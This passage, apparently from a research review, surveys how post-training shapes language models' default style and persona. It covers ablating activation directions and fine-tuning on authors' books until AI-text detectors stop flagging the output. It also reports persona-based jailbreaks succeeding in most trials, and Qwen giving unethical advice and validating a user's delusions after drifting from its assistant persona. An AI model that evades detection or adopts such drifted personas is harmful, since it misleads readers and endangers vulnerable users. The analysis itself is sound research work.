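For Tulu 3 and OLMo 3, Pangram's rate fell by only about 6 points, and Binoculars flagged their text more often after the edit than before. Five of the seven large drops come from different sizes of Qwen2.5, so the method clearly worked in only three model families. OLMo 3 is the newest model in the test, and the results for models from 2024 may not carry over to current ones.

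Tulu is the more informative failure because the Allen Institute for AI built it from the same base model that Meta used for its tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, but post-trained it differently. Removing one direction lowered Pangram's rate by 73 points in Meta's version and by 6 in Tulu. Architecture and pretraining can't explain that gap, so the post-training recipe must largely determine whether the style depends on one direction.

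The direction seems to be much the same in Llama and Tulu. When Anand and colleagues compared directions by the words each one favours, Llama's direction and those from Tulu's three training stages had similarities of 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. The finished Tulu model may carry the style along several routes, which would explain why removing the direction worked much better after SFT than after DPO. Averaging may also hide part of the style. If post-training pushes activations one way in essays and the opposite way in stories, the two shifts cancel out in the average, and removing the averaged direction leaves both in place.

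Testing on new openings guards against a lucky choice, but the direction might still affect only Pangram's results, since Pangram was used to choose it. Anand and colleagues repeated the selection with other detectors and got different directions. For Qwen2.5 7B, the direction that worked best against Binoculars lowered its rate to 42% but left Pangram's at 98%. The direction that worked best against Pangram lowered its rate to 14% but left Binoculars' at 71%. The detectors evidently respond to different features of the text, which the model doesn't represent along a single direction.

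Another variation removed from each layer that layer's average difference between the tuned model and its base. If these differences were mainly style, this should have worked at least as well as removing the single direction. It did for Gemma, but Pangram still flagged 86% of Llama's text and 93% of Qwen2.5 7B's, compared with 30% and 14% for the single direction. In many layers, the average difference may therefore have little to do with what Pangram detects.

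### Putting base layers back

PASTA changes a model's activations while it runs, not its weights. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, changed the weights to recover lost diversity. Their method, Selective Layer Restoration, replaces one block of consecutive layers in a tuned model with the same layers from its base model. The hybrid needs no further training and runs at the same speed.

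To choose the layers, they used 40 simple prompts, such as a request for a random whole number from 0 to 5. Quality was the total probability that the model gave to valid answers. Diversity was the entropy of the probabilities $p(a)$ among those valid answers:

$$D = -\sum_a p(a) \log p(a).$$

If all six numbers are equally likely, $D$ is about 1.79. If one has a probability of 90% and the others 2% each, it is about 0.49. The researchers tested every run of layers, which took about half an hour for Llama on one processor. They then chose the run with the highest diversity among those with at least 90% of the tuned model's quality. Counting from 0, these were layers 12–17 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, 17–27 of Gemma 2 9B's 42, and 12–27 of Qwen2.5 7B's 28.

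They then asked the models 40 questions with many right answers, 128 times each. When asked to name an American national park, the tuned Llama model gave Yellowstone in all eight published examples, while the hybrid named eight different parks. The table shows the share of answers that were correct and the share of all valid answers that the model gave at least once. For comparison, the researchers restored the same number of layers at the beginning or end of the network.

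| Layers restored | Llama, correct | Llama, valid answers found | Gemma, correct | Gemma, valid answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.4% | 99.4% | 9.6% |
| First | 97.0% | 20.1% | 99.2% | 9.4% |
| Chosen (middle) | 96.8% | 46.1% | 97.8% | 30.7% |
| Last | 90.1% | 27.4% | 95.1% | 23.0% |

Restoring the first layers did not widen the range of answers. Restoring the middle layers more than doubled the range in Llama and tripled it in Gemma, while lowering accuracy by less than two points. But in Gemma, restoring the last layers recovered more than half as much variety as restoring the middle ones, so the narrowing isn't confined to the middle.

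The table leaves out Qwen because its published figures conflict. Layers 12–27 are the last 16 of Qwen's 28 layers, so the "chosen" and "last" versions should be the same model, but Zhang and colleagues report 97.8% correct answers for one and 69.5% for the other. Their diversity scores for Qwen's poems are also identical to those for its stories. Even if the chosen interval is right, it covers more than half of the network, so it doesn't locate the style precisely.

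In creative writing, the gains were smaller. The average distance in meaning between Llama's poems on the same prompt rose from 0.144 to 0.240, while their score from a judging model fell from 79.0 to 75.4 out of 200. For Gemma's stories, diversity rose from 0.294 to 0.364 and the score fell from 122.6 to 117.7. Across all three models and three kinds of writing, Zhang and colleagues report that diversity rose by 42.5% on average and quality fell by 2.1%, although those averages include the doubtful Qwen figures.

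They also report large gains on mathematics problems, but they used only problems where the tuned model's most likely answer was wrong. Almost any altered version of the model would look better on such a set. However, with 64 attempts per problem, the hybrid Llama solved 95% of them and the tuned model 66%, a gap that is harder to explain by the choice of problems.

Layer restoration and prompting each seem to recover some variety that the other misses. Verbalized sampling, which involves prompting the model for several answers with their probabilities, raised the share of possible valid answers that the tuned Llama model produced to 36.5%. Restoring layers raised it to 46.1%. Combining the two raised it to 64.3%, and 92.4% of the model's answers were correct.

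A hybrid may also behave in ways that neither source model does. When Laubrock swapped activations between base and fine-tuned versions of the same models, the fine-tuned model's activations in one case moved the base model's judgments by more than the whole difference between the two models. Some of the hybrids' variety could similarly come from mismatched layers. The controls make this less likely to be the main explanation, because restoring the first or last layers also creates a mismatch but recovers less. Comparing the hybrid's range of answers with the base model's would show whether the recovered variety is the variety that post-training removed.

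The hybrid model recovers variety but doesn't appear to recover a human style. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, all three stories by the tuned Llama model are about a young girl named Luna. The hybrid's three stories have different characters, including a sea captain, but two of them open with the sun "casting a warm orange glow over" something. If these examples are typical, restoring the middle layers makes the stories more varied but doesn't remove the participial clauses.

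### Did the directions exist before post-training?

An edit can work because post-training built something new, or because it strengthened something the base model already had. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares base and chat models using a crosscoder, a tool that breaks both models' activations into a shared list of features. The usual version labelled 3,176 features as unique to the chat model, but most of these were also in the base model. Most of the features that an improved version labelled as unique were specific to the chat model. So post-training seems to add some new features, though fewer than the older method suggested.

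Other comparisons suggest that tuning strengthens what is already in the base model. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) finds that instruction tuning concentrates the differences between prompts into fewer, cleaner directions within a structure that base models already have. In the flattery mechanism studied in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, the tuned model's ten most important early attention heads (parts of a layer that fetch information from other tokens) had more than twice the effect that the same heads had in the base model.

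*From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) examined the habit of explaining things by analogy in seven pairs of base and tuned models. For 600 topics, such as how bar codes work, Xu averaged the activations for requests to use an analogy and subtracted the average for requests to explain the topic technically. Xu then added the resulting vector to the activations while the model answered a neutral request. In the tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, this raised a combined score for analogy, fluency and following instructions from 3.22 to 3.94 out of 5. Simply asking for an analogy worked better, scoring 4.54.

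All seven base models had such a direction, but the results of adding it varied widely between models. The table shows the best score that one model from each family reached with the vector added.

| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.36 | 3.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.35 | 3.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.05 | 3.14 |

Xu concludes that the direction is present in every base model but has no useful effect until the model has been trained on enough instructions. The Qwen base model could already use the direction because its pretraining contained a good deal of instruction data, while Gemma's contained none. If Xu is right, instruction tuning partly teaches a model to use distinctions it had already learned.

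The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Any two sets of differently worded prompts have different average activations, so finding a direction in every base model was almost guaranteed. A low combined score could also reflect either a lack of analogies or a failure to answer, because the score is a harmonic mean and one low component pulls it down sharply. Gemma's base models scored about 1.2 for following instructions in every condition, so even with perfect analogies and fluency, they couldn't have scored above 2.4. The tuned Qwen 14B scored 2.98 without a vector on a similar set of prompts, so the base model's 3.05 doesn't show that the vector did much.

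A better measure for base models is how far the vector moves the probabilities of the next token, because that doesn't require a sensible answer. In Gemma 2 9B, this shift, measured as KL divergence, was 0.094 for the tuned version and never above 0.018 for the base version, which supports Xu. But it was only 0.004 for the tuned Qwen 32B, which he takes as a sign that the model was already using the direction. A low value can't be evidence both that a direction has no effect and that it is fully in use. His result for Gemma is suggestive, but he tested only this one habit.

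### Writing a style into the weights

The same kind of contrast can also be used to add a style permanently. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, compared a tuned model's activations with and without a system prompt describing the style, over 10,000 instructions. They then used the normalised difference, $r$, to edit every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

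$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^\top W.$$

This multiplies the component of a layer's output along $r$ by $1+\alpha$. Changing the plus sign to a minus and setting $\alpha = 1$ would remove the direction, as PASTA does, but by editing the weights.

The eight styles were happy, sad, concise, verbose, poetic, rap, Chinese and French. GPT-4o judged whether Llama 3 8B's replies had the requested style and rated their quality out of 10.

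| Method | Replies in the requested style | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 99% | 7.62 |
| Training with DPO | 82% | 7.71 |
| Weight edit | 95% | 7.13 |

In Xu and Sheng's figures, a system prompt produced single styles more reliably than the edit did, although they write that the edit is much more reliable. The edit did better only when styles were combined, scoring 95% for a style both pessimistic and poetic, compared with 75% for a system prompt in the mixed-style test. The edit also lowered Llama's score on a test of truthfulness from 59.1% to 55.6%, but hardly changed its general knowledge.

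These results show that a single direction is enough to induce several broad styles. They don't show that it can do more than a prompt, because the direction came from a prompt that already induced the style. The edit also failed at narrower characters, such as a botanist who specialises in subtropical orchids. When a request was harmful, the model typically gave its usual short refusal without the added style. PASTA gets its direction from the base model instead, so it could in principle change parts of the default style that no prompt removes. A direct test would be to give the edited model Reinhart and colleagues' task of continuing a person's text, and count its participial clauses and nominalisations.

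### Where a change is largest and where it matters

The layers that change most in training needn't be the ones whose changes matter most. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* that SFT leaves the middle layers fairly stable and the final layers are most sensitive to it. Yet training only middle layers beat a standard parameter-efficient fine-tuning method by up to 10.2% on school mathematics. These results concern abilities, not style, but they fit the finding that small changes in the middle of the network can have large effects on diversity.

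How large a change appears also depends on how researchers measure it. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found that activations before and after supervised fine-tuning point in almost the same direction, but that the individual features in them, identified with a tool trained on the base model, differ substantially. Some of that difference may arise because the tool fits the base model better, but overall similarity is still a poor guide to whether anything important has changed.

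If removing a direction changes the output, the model was using that direction, but it may not be the whole mechanism. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested both adding and removing a direction for another behaviour, which it calls derailing. Adding the direction was enough to produce derailing, but removing it only lowered the number of cases from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. For the assistant style, Anand and colleagues ran only the removal test. Adding their direction to a base model would show whether it is enough to produce the style or is only one of the things the style needs.

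A single direction in the activations is also compatible with changes throughout the weights. The direction may act like a main switch that makes later layers produce the assistant style. Post-training could have changed many layers so that they turn the switch on, and many more so that they respond to it with participial clauses, tidy paragraphs and closing summaries. Removing the direction would suppress all of these features at once, without showing which weights had changed or how many.

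## How much further training does it take to replace the style?

A few hundred passages by one author may be enough to replace an assistant's style in fiction. After training on single authors' books, GPT-4o wrote excerpts that detectors almost never flagged as AI-written and that trained writers preferred to other writers' imitations. Fine-tuning helped much less when smaller models imitated social media users. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers used different kinds of detector and some of the smaller models had no assistant style to begin with.

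### Training on one author's books

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) chose 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, and one passage by each. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes were asked to write passages of up to 450 words with the same content, in the author's style. The prompt contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of the original passage. This was far more information than the three Amazon reviews that Gupta and Ishihara used, so a failure is harder to attribute to a lack of samples.

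The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. Each copy learned to write an excerpt when given its description, a length and the author's name. Since the description supplies the events, the copy mainly has to learn how the author tells them. The researchers excluded the passages used in the test from the training data.

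The model for Tony Tulathimutte was trained on two books and the one for Haruki Murakami on 22. At 50,000 to 80,000 words per book, that is roughly 200–350 excerpts for Tulathimutte and 2,500–4,000 for Murakami. Most models were trained on their data three times. Training a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. At the stated price of $25 per million training tokens, the median cost covers about 3 million tokens, probably including the repeats. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, about a million times as many.

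The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers recruited through the site Prolific judged the results, though no writer judged their own work. They compared one human and one AI passage without knowing which was which. For quality, they chose the better-written passage. For style, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the choices behind them. For the trained writers' judgments of style, the ratio after fine-tuning was 8.16, but they did not choose the AI passage eight times as often as the human one. The ratio divides the odds that the AI passage wins by the odds that the human one does. If the AI passage wins with probability $p$, this gives

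$$\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2.$$

A ratio of 8.16 therefore means odds of about 2.9 to 1, or 74% of choices. The table shows all the results as shares of choices.

| Judges | Question | Chose AI, prompted | Chose AI, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
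| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

The trained writers reversed their preference on both questions. Their judgments of style are also more reliable, because general readers hardly agreed with each other. For the style of prompted passages, agreement was 0.10 among general readers and 0.58 among trained writers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With both groups' judgments pooled, the fine-tuned model beat the human imitators on style for 29 of the 30 authors.

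*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI was only prompted, and AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. Those figures match 124 of the 150 prompted pairs and 56 of the 90 fine-tuned ones, so they probably count the majority verdict on each pair. The study has the same number of expert writers and the same design as the earlier one, so it is apparently a further analysis rather than an independent replication. It also reports the judges' reasons. Experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery and syntax, while lay judges mostly wrote about flow and clarity.

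### Is the assistant style gone or only hidden?

Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither detector flagged any human passage. Each of the 30 fine-tuned models contributed one passage, so Pangram's 3% is a single passage. The drop is far too large to be chance, but Pangram's true rate for fine-tuned passages could be as high as about 17%.

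The researchers also had ordinary GPT-4o correct the grammar and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned passages. This may have helped the passages in the judgments of quality, but it is unlikely to explain the low detection rate, since GPT-4o's edits would tend to add its usual style.

The difference is easy to see in the imitations of Ottessa Moshfegh, about a woman whose friend Reva dies in the September 11 attacks. The prompted Gemini called the footage "a haunting reminder of the fragility of life". The fine-tuned GPT-4o began with a phone call in which Reva says, "I gotta go, weirdo. I'm at the gym."

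Chakrabarty and colleagues measured clichés by having Claude Opus 4.1 list them and keeping only those that two of the researchers independently confirmed. In the prompted passages, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between a high Pangram score and the trained writers' dislike. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that fine-tuning reduces the artificial features of the text rather than just masking them.

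The conclusion is plausible, but this evidence for it is indirect. After fine-tuning, almost every passage had a low Pangram score, so there was little variation left for clichés to explain. The share they explained could have fallen even if the passages had as many clichés as before. Comparing the number of clichés per 100 words, or counting participial clauses and nominalisations, would be more direct. The trained writers' change of mind is better evidence, because if fine-tuning had only hidden the clichés from Pangram, readers who disliked clichés should have gone on disliking the passages.

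Fine-tuning on more of an author's text didn't produce better imitations. The correlation between the amount of text and the improvement over prompting was below 0.1 for both style and quality. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly drew on what GPT-4o had already learned about these well-known authors, because a model learning a style from scratch should benefit from more examples. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models for four authors with a lot of text were trained on it for only one pass. Nobody tested less than two books' worth, so the minimum amount of text needed could be much lower.

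As a further control, researchers could ask the model trained on Atwood to imitate Murakami. If the assistant style disappeared there too, the training would have weakened that default in general. If it didn't, the model would have learned something specific to Atwood.

### Why fine-tuning did less for social media replies

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, found no such reversal. They had nine open models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, in the style of particular users. Eight of the models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and the ninth had 70 billion.

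The researchers started with a plain prompt, then added, one at a time, a description of the user's persona, ten of the user's earlier replies, related posts by the same user, and finally fine-tuning on the training set. For each set-up, they trained a classifier based on BERT, an older language model, to tell the model's replies from human ones. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the classifier couldn't tell them apart.

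The persona description made little difference to detection accuracy, and sometimes made the replies easier to detect. With that description alone, accuracy never fell below 85%. Adding the earlier replies lowered it by about 2 to 6 points, and adding the related posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning had mixed effects. The base models were generally the hardest to detect, but even in their best set-ups they were recognised with 75–85% accuracy. Picking the most human-looking of 20 replies typically lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points.

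The mixed effects of fine-tuning make more sense when we separate tuned models from base models. Tuned models were easier to detect at the start, and fine-tuning tended to make them harder to detect. The models that became noticeably easier to detect were mainly base models. We should expect roughly this pattern if fine-tuning removes an assistant style, because a base model has little of that style to remove. The effect on tuned models is in the same direction as the effect on GPT-4o, but much smaller.

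Fine-tuning was tested only as the last step, after the examples and related posts had already made the replies less detectable. Its measured effect is therefore what it added to a prompt that was already fairly good. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, fine-tuning replaced the sample excerpts.

The largest difference is probably the detector. Pangram was trained to recognise ordinary AI text, and nobody retrained it on the fine-tuned GPT-4o's writing. Pagan and colleagues trained their BERT classifier on the replies it had to detect, so it could use any difference from human writing, including new ones. To see what set the replies apart, they trained a separate classifier on simple features such as word counts and emojis. In the best set-ups, average word length became that classifier's most useful cue, replacing hashtags and emojis on X. Although Pangram's 3% shows that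 the familiar assistant style had gone, the BERT classifier's accuracy of at least 75% shows that the replies still differed from human writing in some way, which needn't be the assistant style.

A sentence also gives a classifier very little evidence, so 75% accuracy is high. If the classifier's errors were independent across replies, a majority vote over eleven replies from the same account would be right about 97% of the time.

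Several other differences could contribute:

- **Training data:** each GPT-4o model specialised in one author, while the social media models learned from a training set covering many users.
- **Task:** GPT-4o received a detailed summary of what to write, but the smaller models had to guess what a user would say. A reply can be in the right style and still stand out because nobody would have said it.
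- **Model:** GPT-4o was a far more capable model than most of the nine. Size alone is unlikely to be the explanation, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the small models.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training a new classifier on passages by the fine-tuned GPT-4o and by the real authors. They would need many more than 30 passages, but the fine-tuned models already exist and generating 100,000 words costs about $3. The classifier would probably do better than chance, because Sun and colleagues' classifiers easily told models apart.

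### Small updates and distilled models

Training that isn't aimed at style changes it much less. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, the researchers fine-tuned the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 1,200 worked mathematics problems, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves the original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and learns a correction $\Delta W$, the product of two much thinner matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the correction has about 131,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The researchers then applied the correction at different strengths:

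$$W_\alpha = W_0 + \alpha\,\Delta W,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 1. Each version answered the same 799 general prompts, and classifiers tried to tell its answers from those of the original model or of the version one step weaker.

| Comparison | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted model and original | 58–60% | 68–70% |
| Adapted model and next weaker version | 51–53% | 55–57% |

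These accuracies are averages over all strengths and two sets of mathematics problems, and the ranges cover four kinds of features. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Llama became steadily easier to distinguish from the original model as $\alpha$ rose, and a new fingerprint didn't appear at any obvious threshold. Neighbouring versions of Llama were almost impossible to tell apart.

Training on about a thousand mathematics problems therefore detectably changed answers that had nothing to do with mathematics, but an accuracy of 60% indicates only a small change in style. By comparison, Sun and colleagues could almost perfectly distinguish copies of Qwen trained on two different assistants' answers. The style of the training examples seems to matter more than further training itself.

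Distillation trains a smaller student model to reproduce a larger teacher's behaviour, so the student might inherit the teacher's style. The same researchers tested three student-teacher pairs, both on the original answers and on paraphrases without layout, capitals or punctuation.

| Teacher and student | Original answers | Stripped paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | 74.6% | 65.6% |
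| Mistral NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B | 99.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 2 2B | 77.9% | 62.8% |

The Llama student was easier to distinguish from its teacher than any two of the Llama models in the study were from each other. The students are smaller than their teachers and may have had different post-training, so distillation may not explain the whole difference. A classifier needs only one reliable difference to separate two otherwise similar models, so a student could still have inherited much of its teacher's style even when accuracy is high. A better test of inheritance would be to train a classifier on the teacher and several unrelated models, then measure how often it labels the student's text as the teacher's.

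### Do tuned models drift back towards pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that post-training might be easy to undo because tuned models are elastic. In their account, further training tends to return models to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, because pretraining used so much more data.

Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, so training on several datasets resembles designing one code for all of them. If the code has limited capacity, it saves the most space by fitting the largest dataset best. Now suppose that a small new dataset disturbs the model. Under their assumptions, the fit to each older dataset changes in inverse proportion to its size:

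$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2.$$

Here $|D_1|$ and $|D_2|$ are the sizes of the pretraining and post-training data, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes in the KL divergence between the model and each dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this relationship to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger, the fit to the post-training data changes 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

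The derivation assumes the model learns from all the datasets together. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and usually includes no pretraining text, so recent examples count for far more than their share of the total. The derivation also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, an assumption Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. It is therefore safer to treat the formula as an analogy and look at the experiments.

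In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned base models and saved three successive versions of each. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers (forward) and later versions on earlier versions' answers (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, but the size of the gap varied. For Llama 2 7B on one dataset, the loss was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward, while in another case the figures were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The lower loss may mean that the model returns more easily to an earlier state, or only that the earlier versions' answers were more predictable.

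In another experiment, closer to style, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training wrote more positively at first, but their positivity then fell faster and levelled off at a lower point than in models with less. The same pattern appeared with safe and unsafe answers, and the initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

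However, training on negative reviews teaches a model to write negatively, so the fall isn't necessarily a return to pretraining. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) ran a better control in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They trained models to give safe answers, then fine-tuned them on general instructions unrelated to safety. Safety still declined, and it declined faster when the safe answers had been less varied.

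Their theory explains why variety might matter. Let $a$ be the probability that the model gives the desired kind of answer. Let $p_i$ be the probabilities of the possible next words within desired answers, and $q_j$ those within other answers. In the simplest case, the pull on $a$ from the model's current state is proportional to

$$-a\sum_i p_i^2 + (1-a)\sum_j q_j^2.$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.9 and the other answers have ten equally likely next words, so $\sum_j q_j^2$ is 0.1. If every desired answer starts with the same word, the pull is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If the desired answers also have ten equally likely words, it is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. A model that has learned one stock response is therefore much easier to push away from it. Huang and colleagues didn't measure these pulls directly, and the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data.

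Elasticity undoes harmful training as well as good training. Models that had learned harmful behaviour lost most of it after a few steps of training on ordinary answers. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends Ji and colleagues' account to individual examples, and proposes that those furthest from the tuned model's own predictions do the most to push the model back towards its earlier behaviour. These would presumably include literary prose in an unusual style.

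Elasticity is consistent with the finding that a little training can displace the assistant style, but doesn't specifically predict it. Training on Murakami's books moved GPT-4o's style towards his, which could happen without any tendency to return to pretraining. Elasticity also doesn't easily explain why Zhou and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples to produce the assistant style. Huang and colleagues' version, in which recent and narrow training is easy to reverse in either direction, fits both findings better. It also suggests that a tuned model's loss of variety could make its style easier to replace.

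A direct test would be to fine-tune a tuned model on material with no particular style and check whether its prose moves towards the base model's. The mathematics experiment was close to this test, but the researchers compared the adapted models only with the tuned originals. Counting Biber's features in answers from the base, tuned and adapted models would show the direction of the change.

### Replacing a style without erasing it

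A style that has disappeared from a model's output can still be easy to bring back. Huang and colleagues trained models on one kind of behaviour, reversed it with further training, and then taught it again. Models trained for longer in the first stage relearned the behaviour faster, even though all the models had returned to roughly their original behaviour before the last stage began. The result held for safety, harmful behaviour and the sentiment of film reviews. A simple pull towards pretraining can't explain it, because the models had kept something from the first stage.

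If the assistant style behaves the same way, training on a few typical chatbot answers might restore it in a model that had learned to write like Atwood. That model may even still use the assistant style for other kinds of request. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested their models only on requests like those in training, so we don't know how the Atwood model would answer a question about tax.

Even with these limits, the experiment shows that a style that resists prompting can be easy to replace by training. The assistant style persisted when the prompt included 20 excerpts and a description of the author's style, but it largely disappeared from GPT-4o's fiction after training on as few as two books.

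## Does a persistent style mean a stable persona or fixed values?

A persistent style is weak evidence of a stable persona, and even weaker evidence of fixed values. Some models drift away from the assistant persona in emotional conversations. Training on a few thousand examples of bad advice can lead a model to recommend crimes. Some trained behaviours survive later training, but the best-known example didn't appear in ordinary use, so it couldn't be detected from the model's style.

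Inferring fixed values from a persistent style requires three assumptions: that whatever resists prompting also resists other kinds of change, that style and character change together, and that dispositions are about as hard to change as style. Developers use the same training to shape how a model writes and how it behaves, so a style that prompts can't shift may seem to show that post-training fixed the style firmly, and probably fixed the model's honesty and refusals just as firmly. But fine-tuning counts against the first assumption, because it replaced an assistant style that detailed prompts had failed to shift. The other two assumptions require evidence about personas and dispositions themselves.

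### The assistant as one character among many

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default persona inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote system prompts for 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and asked each character the same 240 questions, including how it views people who take credit for others' work. They used a judging model to help discard answers that weren't in character. For each character, they then averaged each open model's middle-layer activations over the remaining answers.

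This gives one point per character. The direction along which the points varied most was nearly the same in all three models. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, bards and ghosts at the other, and the ordinary assistant was almost at the extreme of the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as a difference between two averages:

$$v = \mu_{assistant} - \mu_{roles},$$

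where $\mu_{roles}$ is the average over all the characters that the model fully adopted.

Moving activations along this axis changed who the model claimed to be. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally answered that it was Qwen. When its activations were pushed away from the assistant end, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Llama and Gemma, when pushed further, began to write mystical, theatrical prose. This is unsurprising, since a bard's answers differ from a consultant's in both wording and outlook. Because moving along the axis changes style and character together, it can't show whether the two are separable.

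Part of the persona seems to come from pretraining. When the researchers moved two base models towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often mentioned a religious purpose. Post-training apparently built the assistant from helpful human characters that the base model could already play.

### Conversations that pull a model out of character

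Lu and colleagues tested how well the three models stay in character by having other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether AI is conscious.

Requests for a particular authorial voice, such as a rougher, more ironic one, also moved models away from the assistant persona. This is some evidence that style and persona are connected, so someone who asks only for a different style may also get a somewhat different character.

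The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. So the model can return to the assistant's usual range rather than sliding further away with every turn. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice whenever the user asked for it. After several ordinary how-to questions, it was back in the usual range, and it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

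Leaving the assistant persona makes harmful behaviour more likely but doesn't determine it. The correlation between a model's position relative to that persona in one turn and its rate of harmful answers in the next was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15–27% of the variation. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

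The researchers then tried to hold the persona in place by setting a minimum value $\tau$ for the activation's component along the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0).$$

Suppose $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 5. If an activation $h$ has a component of 7 along $v$, it doesn't change, because the minimum of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0. If the component is 3, the edit adds $2v$, which raises it to 5. The edit therefore acts only when the model drifts, whereas Anand and colleagues' ablation always removes a direction.

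In Qwen and Llama, this capping cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks (prompts that use a persona to get round a model's safety training) by nearly 60%, with almost no loss on four tests of ability. Without capping, these jailbreaks worked 65–89% of the time across the three models, so more than a quarter would still work after a cut of that size. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold using these results, so the effect on new jailbreaks may be smaller.

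Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona. They tested open models without reasoning, and other models played the users, so current commercial models may be more stable. They also didn't measure style. In one conversation, after drifting far from the assistant persona, Qwen encouraged a user's delusions about AI by writing, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real". Many readers would recognise that construction as typical of chatbots. One example proves little, but it shows how a model could still write like the assistant after losing the assistant's judgment. Counting Biber's features at each turn of these conversations would show whether the style usually persists when the persona drifts.

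### Do style and persona drift together?

Lu and colleagues studied models that started in their default persona, while Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, used system prompts to give models a different manner and tested how long it lasted. They used 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, on entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. Three models answered every script three times, once with a system prompt to be sarcastic, once with a system prompt to be cold and impersonal, and once with neither. A judging model scored each reply on 7-point scales for qualities such as empathy and inappropriateness.

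The table shows the average distance between the scores of the prompted reply and those of the default reply to the same message. The last column comes from a separate test in which the system prompt told the model to adopt a deliberately unethical and psychologically harmful persona.

| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late | Harmful persona (100 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
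| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 | All blocked |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 | All refused or overridden |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 | All accepted |

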